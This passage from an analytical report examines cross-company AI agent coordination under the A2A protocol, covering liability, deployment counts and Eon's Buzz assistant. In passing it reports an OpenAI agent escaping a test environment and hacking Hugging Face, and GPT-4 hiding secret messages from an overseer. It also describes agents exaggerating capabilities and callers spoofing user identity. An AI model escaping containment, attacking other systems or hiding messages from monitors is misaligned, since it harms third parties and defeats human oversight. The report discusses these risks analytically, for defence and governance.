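Identity binding would have done little to help the Zurich shipment, because all the companies already knew whom they were dealing with. A rollback could have restored the original departure date if someone had noticed the problem in time, but it could not have reversed the damage to the yoghurt. Commitment devices come closest to what was missing, but a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, needs a reliable digital source for physical facts such as the temperature inside a truck.

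Chan and colleagues identify several other weaknesses. Easy rollbacks could make companies less careful about supervising their agents. Certificates can mislead. TrustARC certified websites' privacy practices but often did not carry out the checks it claimed, and one study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it. Adoption is also uneven, because an oversight layer helps the first company that installs it, while an agent ID is useful only once others recognise it.

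Several proposals from 2026 take these ideas further. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign the record of its own agent's actions, and that all participants agree in advance on how to respond to a data leak. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "liability firebreaks" in long chains of delegation, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. If the food company had made this a condition of the job, the broker's agent would have had to do one or the other before it asked for a later truck.

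*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace an agent to an account when the victim doesn't know who runs it. An authorised investigator puts a unique string, such as an invented reference code, into text that the agent will read. The company that hosts the agent's model then searches its logs from a short period for the string and finds the account. The paper reports near-perfect detection when the operator doesn't try to evade it. The method doesn't work when operators host the model themselves, and it identifies an account, not the decision that caused a loss.

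They cite a real case from 2026, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test. It became clear who was responsible only when the two investigations connected. The case is strong evidence that companies need a faster way to trace agents, even when no person intends harm, but much weaker evidence for a coordination standard, since the companies were not working on a joint task.

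### How better coordination could add risk

Chan and colleagues warn that better cooperation within a group can harm people outside it. Price cartels are unstable because each member has a reason to undercut the others in secret, and enforceable promises would remove that weakness. An extension that lets a carrier guarantee a truck might also let five carriers guarantee one another a minimum price.

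This risk is still conjecture, because nobody has tested how a coordination standard affects collusion. The case of the German petrol stations suggests that withholding a standard would not prevent collusion. A standard could even help prevent it, because structured messages leave less room for hidden signals than free text. Hammond and colleagues describe a study by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4 got secret messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. But a market regulator would need access to the structured messages, which companies may want to keep private.

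Better coordination could also spread mistakes faster. If every agent reacts automatically to a notice of change, one wrong notice could cancel a dozen bookings before a person reads it. Reid and colleagues point to the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading helped to briefly wipe about $1 trillion off US share values. They recommend delays and circuit breakers, which pause activity when too much changes at once. A sensible freight system would deliver warnings immediately but wait before cancelling or rebooking anything expensive.

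A universal coordination layer could become a single point of failure. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, lets any network claim, without proof, to have a route to any other. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. Network operators have been slow to adopt a version of BGP that can verify such claims. Chan and colleagues cite this history to warn of lock-in, since a flawed protocol is hard to replace once everyone depends on it.

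The BGP case is the best precedent for this concern because an honest mistake in a valid format caused harm around the world. It is a good reason to check the sender's authority from the start and to plan for upgrades. It is a stronger argument against a central service that every job must use than against a small optional extension that companies could switch off.

### What contracts and liability already cover

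Ordinary contracts could fill part of the gap without a new protocol. Suppose the carrier's contract had allowed a change of departure only with the food company's written consent. The carrier would then have had a reason to make its software refuse the broker's request, and would probably have owed compensation if the software had accepted it.

Sources disagree about how well liability works for agents. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility is neither clear nor enforceable under current designs, and *AI Identity* (2026) claims that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. Even without a special framework, general rules on contracts and reasonable care still apply to agents' owners.

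Hammond and colleagues see two difficulties in applying those rules. If neither the developer nor the user could reasonably have expected an agent's behaviour, perhaps nobody is liable for it, and there is little case law on what they should expect. If several agents contributed to a loss, a court has to divide the responsibility. Joint and several liability could help by letting the injured party recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, who then settle their shares among themselves.

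Liability prevents harm only if companies expect to pay for the harm they cause. They are less likely to expect this when the loss is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit, or when the evidence is spread across four companies' logs. Contracts also protect only the parties who sign them. The clinic's patients and the drivers who paid more for petrol had no agreement with any of the agents' owners, so they would have to rely on regulators and the general law.

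## What deployments show

How often honest agents cause harm together depends partly on how many companies let their agents work together. A2A has many declared supporters, but there is much less evidence of its use. Most published accounts describe agents that belong to a single company.

### Supporters and users

In April 2026 the Linux Foundation reported that more than 150 organisations supported A2A, up from more than 50 a year earlier. Microsoft had built the protocol into Azure AI Foundry and Copilot Studio, and Amazon had built it into Bedrock AgentCore Runtime. Companies use these services to create and run their own agents. In the same announcement, the foundation mentioned production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but did not name any company that uses A2A in its own business.

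It doesn't define "support" either. A software supplier might count as supporting A2A because it endorses the protocol, sells a product that can send A2A messages, or has customers who send them every day. Built-in cloud support makes the protocol easy to try, but a company can use Copilot Studio for years without connecting it to anyone else's agent.

In August, A2A Protocol still put the number of backers at over 150 and said that ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use A2A to connect workflows across their products. All four sell business software, so this is better evidence of what their products can do than of how much customers use the feature.

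Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, writes that A2A "continues to have low usage" and that the most advanced work with several agents still takes place on one machine. Dougherty gives no figures for either claim, but is a supporter of A2A who has built a program for using it. The program connects a person to an agent rather than two agents to each other. Dougherty chose A2A because many frameworks support it, which makes it easy to switch frameworks later.

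The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A, gives a similar picture of AI agents in general. Its *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon*, from October 2026, reports on a panel discussion with people from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, among others. One heading says that enterprises "are still experimenting", and another calls identity and authorisation the next big unlock. The claim that enterprises are still experimenting is more credible because it goes against the foundation's interest in showing that companies already rely on its projects. It doesn't contradict the announcements, since a company can run one agent in production and still be experimenting with the rest.

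### Counting Agent Cards

Outsiders can look for public Agent Cards, though they can't see how many A2A messages companies exchange. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) describes a scan of the 22,341 web hosts listed in APIs.io, a catalogue of companies whose services other software can call. The scan looked for a card on each host at A2A's standard address and at the address that older versions used. It got responses from 20,185 hosts and found cards from 65 providers, or about one provider for every 310 hosts that responded.

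The catalogue has also published higher counts in *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026) and the undated *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*. The November figure comes from Lane's *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish* (2026) and covers only cards that passed the catalogue's checks.

| Date in 2026 | Providers with a card | Cards that passed |
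|---|---|---|
| July | 65 | 10 |
| 16 September | 226 | 160 |
| not given | 421 | 258 |
| November | not given | 934 |

Public cards are becoming more common, but the table overstates how fast. The number of providers more than tripled between July and 16 September, probably because of a wider search as well as new cards. In September, APIs.io opened a registry where agents could register themselves, which may have raised later counts.

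The grades are less reliable than the counts. In September APIs.io found that 52 of its 226 grades had been wrong, 46 of them too harsh. Some of its rules also seem to come from an older version of A2A. The July scan treated `supportedInterfaces` as an error, although specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists it as a required field. In September, 53 of the 56 failing cards lacked a `protocolVersion`, and at least 33 of those 53 failed no other check. Version 1.0 puts this field inside each entry of `supportedInterfaces`, so a check that looks only at the top level of the card would reject correct cards.

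This also weakens a claim in API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), a report that Lane's site produced with AI from the July scan. According to the report, the companies with the best programming interfaces were the ones that got their cards wrong. That may be true, or the companies may have followed a newer version than the scan did. The report also notes that only 65 providers had published a card, while A2A's specification had 25,221 stars on GitHub, where developers use stars to bookmark projects. That comparison doesn't depend on the grades.

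Even a correct card is weak evidence that an agent does useful work for outsiders. In November, *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work* (Lane, 2026) reported that most of the companies examined in a series of comparisons had a card with one generic skill, hosted by their documentation platform. If such platforms create cards automatically, the number of cards can rise without the companies deciding to publish them. Other cards lead to MCP servers, including those that Pydantic, which makes developer tools, and Phish.in, an archive of concert recordings, had in July. Lane concludes that companies want a standard way to describe what they offer to agents, and that A2A itself is incidental.

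Several of the longest cards in the catalogue belong to small firms that charge for each call. Sirenic offers 116 skills for looking up company records, and Coin Railz sells 80 services to agents. A client can buy a single record without agreeing on a plan with the seller, so these firms need little beyond discovery and invocation.

The scan could also miss much real use. Companies can keep cards behind a login or in a private catalogue, and a carrier that deals only with existing customers has little reason to publish its card. The scan checks only for A2A cards, so its figures don't measure how many agents use ANP, which has a different standard address.

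### Eon: twenty agents inside, three outside

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (August 2026), Rachel Neriya Schifter describes Buzz, an assistant that the cloud data company Eon built to answer questions about a company's cloud systems, customer records, support requests and call transcripts. One question can involve all four, so a root agent picks a specialist agent, passes it the question and assembles the reply.

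About twenty specialists run in the same service as the root agent, which reaches them through ordinary function calls. Eon put three kinds of specialist behind A2A, each for a different reason:

- The triage agent has access to production systems that Buzz should not have, and its developers release it together with Eon's backend.
- The Eon agent interprets a customer's data using agreed definitions, and changes whenever the data model does.
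- A customer may want to add an agent that its own staff built, whose code Eon will never see.

Eon could have written its own connections for the first two, but it would have had to build and maintain logins, retries, streaming and task tracking for each. It couldn't have done this for agents it had never seen. Schifter writes only that customers "may want" to add their own agents, so it is unclear how many have.

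The Agent Card proved the most useful part of A2A. To add an agent, a customer's administrator enters its address and credentials. Buzz then fetches the card and turns it into a tool for the root agent. The root agent's model uses the card's skill descriptions and example questions to decide when to call the tool. Eon doesn't have to release new code. A2A's loose descriptions work well here because the root agent only has to match a plain-language question to a suitable specialist.

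They also allow the capability attacks described earlier, since an agent could attract questions by exaggerating its skills. Eon added a setting that determines whether the root agent may choose a new agent by itself or only when a user names that agent. Eon also checks every address it receives, to prevent the kind of request forgery that Li and colleagues tested.

### Who is asking, and where the answer came from

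Eon had to work around two gaps in the protocol. One concerned the identity of the person asking. Two teams may define "active customer" differently, and they may be allowed to see different records. A2A has no dedicated place for the asker's identity, so the remote agent would normally answer on the basis of the calling software's identity. Eon puts the missing information into the context identifier, in this form:

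```
ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}
```

The remote agent extracts the user's name and reads the data with that user's token. Schifter warns that this works because Eon owns both agents. An outside agent would have no reason to interpret the identifier the same way. If it did, and trusted the name without further proof, a dishonest caller could insert another user's name.

The problem gets worse when an agent passes the request on. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, warns that the user's identity gets lost after two hand-offs, and asks whose token should accompany the request when it reaches the final system. Lotfi and colleagues found a similar weakness when they formally analysed A2A. Eon's experience shows that this matters even when no attacker is involved, because an agent that doesn't know who is asking can answer a different question from the one the user meant.

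The other gap, which Schifter calls the biggest, was provenance, a record of where an answer came from. If Buzz reports that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, a colleague checking the number may need to know which records it covers and what counted as a success. A2A didn't carry enough of this information, so Eon wrote an extension. Similarly, if an insurer's agent reported that a shipment was covered, the food company's assistant would need to know which departure date the agent had checked.

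Other developers have run into related problems after splitting one system into separate agents. Microsoft's *Passing Context Between Agents in Multi-Agent A2A Systems* (2026) discusses follow-up questions. If a user asks one agent about the truck to Lyon and then asks another "When does it arrive?", the second agent needs the earlier exchange to know what "it" means. A single agent would already have that exchange in memory. The customer in *Using A2A Extensions for Injecting Session State into ADK Agents* needed an extension to share such information.

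Eon found three more problems in production, but Schifter would still choose A2A, mainly because Buzz can read a new agent's abilities at runtime. Eon could have built the rest of the protocol itself, and in a few places effectively did. The post is more informative than most vendors' accounts because it includes the faults, but Eon chose what to disclose, and the foundation that published the post also promotes the protocol.

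The case offers little evidence about coordination between equals, because the root agent decides which specialist gets each question and how to combine the replies. The specialists don't have to agree on how to divide the work or settle disputes. Eon's success therefore supports A2A as a way to find and call agents, and the argument that a central coordinator can do without a standard for joint planning.

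### Across company borders

In a panel discussion reported by The Information, Google's Surapaneni made a similar distinction between the protocols, recommending MCP for a single department with full access to its data and tools, and A2A for work that crosses between silos. Silos can be departments of the same company, so agents working across them may have the same principal. The panel also discussed an operations agent that Cisco's engineers built for their own use.

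Pixel Office EU's *How Autonomous Cross-Ecosystem Agents Connect via Dual-Spec A2A* (2026) describes five services, including a privacy scan, that the company offers to other people's agents. The company reports more than 600 exchanges with agents from other systems. Within 24 hours, it received requests in two versions of A2A and two versions of MCP. Its gateway accepts all four and converts between the old and new names of A2A's operations.

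Pixel Office EU says most public agents fail as soon as they receive a request from software outside their own framework, but it gives no data for this claim and sells a solution to the problem. The causes it lists include changed operation names, cards at the wrong address, and intermediate servers that hold back streamed updates. These are failures of discovery and invocation, which A2A is supposed to have standardised. Such failures are plausible, given that Eon was still using version 0.3 five months after the release of 1.0.

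The 600 exchanges also represent very little business. At the default price of $0.002 per verification, 600 paid requests would bring in $1.20. Pixel Office EU describes some callers as "independent automated evaluators", so some of the traffic may have come from tests rather than customers' work. The company doesn't explain who planned the callers' work. With such small services, the calling agent or its developer presumably decided what to request, and Pixel Office EU's agent only carried it out.

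Advertising may eventually be a harder test, because buyers and sellers of ad space are usually separate companies that want different prices. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes sellers' agents that could answer deal proposals from buyers' agents. The reference agents from IAB Tech Lab, an industry standards body, use MCP as the main route and A2A for conversational queries. They are model implementations for companies to build on, so they don't show how much real trading happens this way.

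### Why so few companies let agents plan together

A lack of coordination rules could be holding companies back. For example, a food company might want its agents to arrange whole shipments with carriers and insurers, but decide against it because nobody can guarantee what happens when a date changes. If missing rules are the obstacle, a good standard would increase use. But most companies may not want such arrangements yet, or may be content to have one coordinator make the plan and let contracts cover the rest. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that A2A leaves the legal relationship between organisations outside the protocol. That may be convenient for companies that already have contracts with each other.

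Either explanation could account for low use. The workarounds are slightly better evidence because they show what developers needed badly enough to build. Eon built a workaround for identity and provenance, and Pixel Office EU built one for incompatible versions. Neither describes building shared commitments or a way to resolve conflicts, but neither system required them.

Low use also makes it hard to learn from a lack of reported disasters. Suppose a company has completed n similar, independent jobs without a serious failure. The highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this record, at the usual 95% level, satisfies:

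```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
```

Even if all 600 of Pixel Office EU's exchanges had succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.5%, and only for simple calls. For a company that had completed just 20 shipments with several agents, the rate could be as high as 14%.

Some failures also never become public. If ten shipments had gone wrong and each had a 10% chance of being reported publicly, there would be a 35% chance that none were. Companies could provide much better evidence by publishing how many jobs involved agents with different principals, how often a plan changed after an agent had made a booking, and how often a person had to step in.
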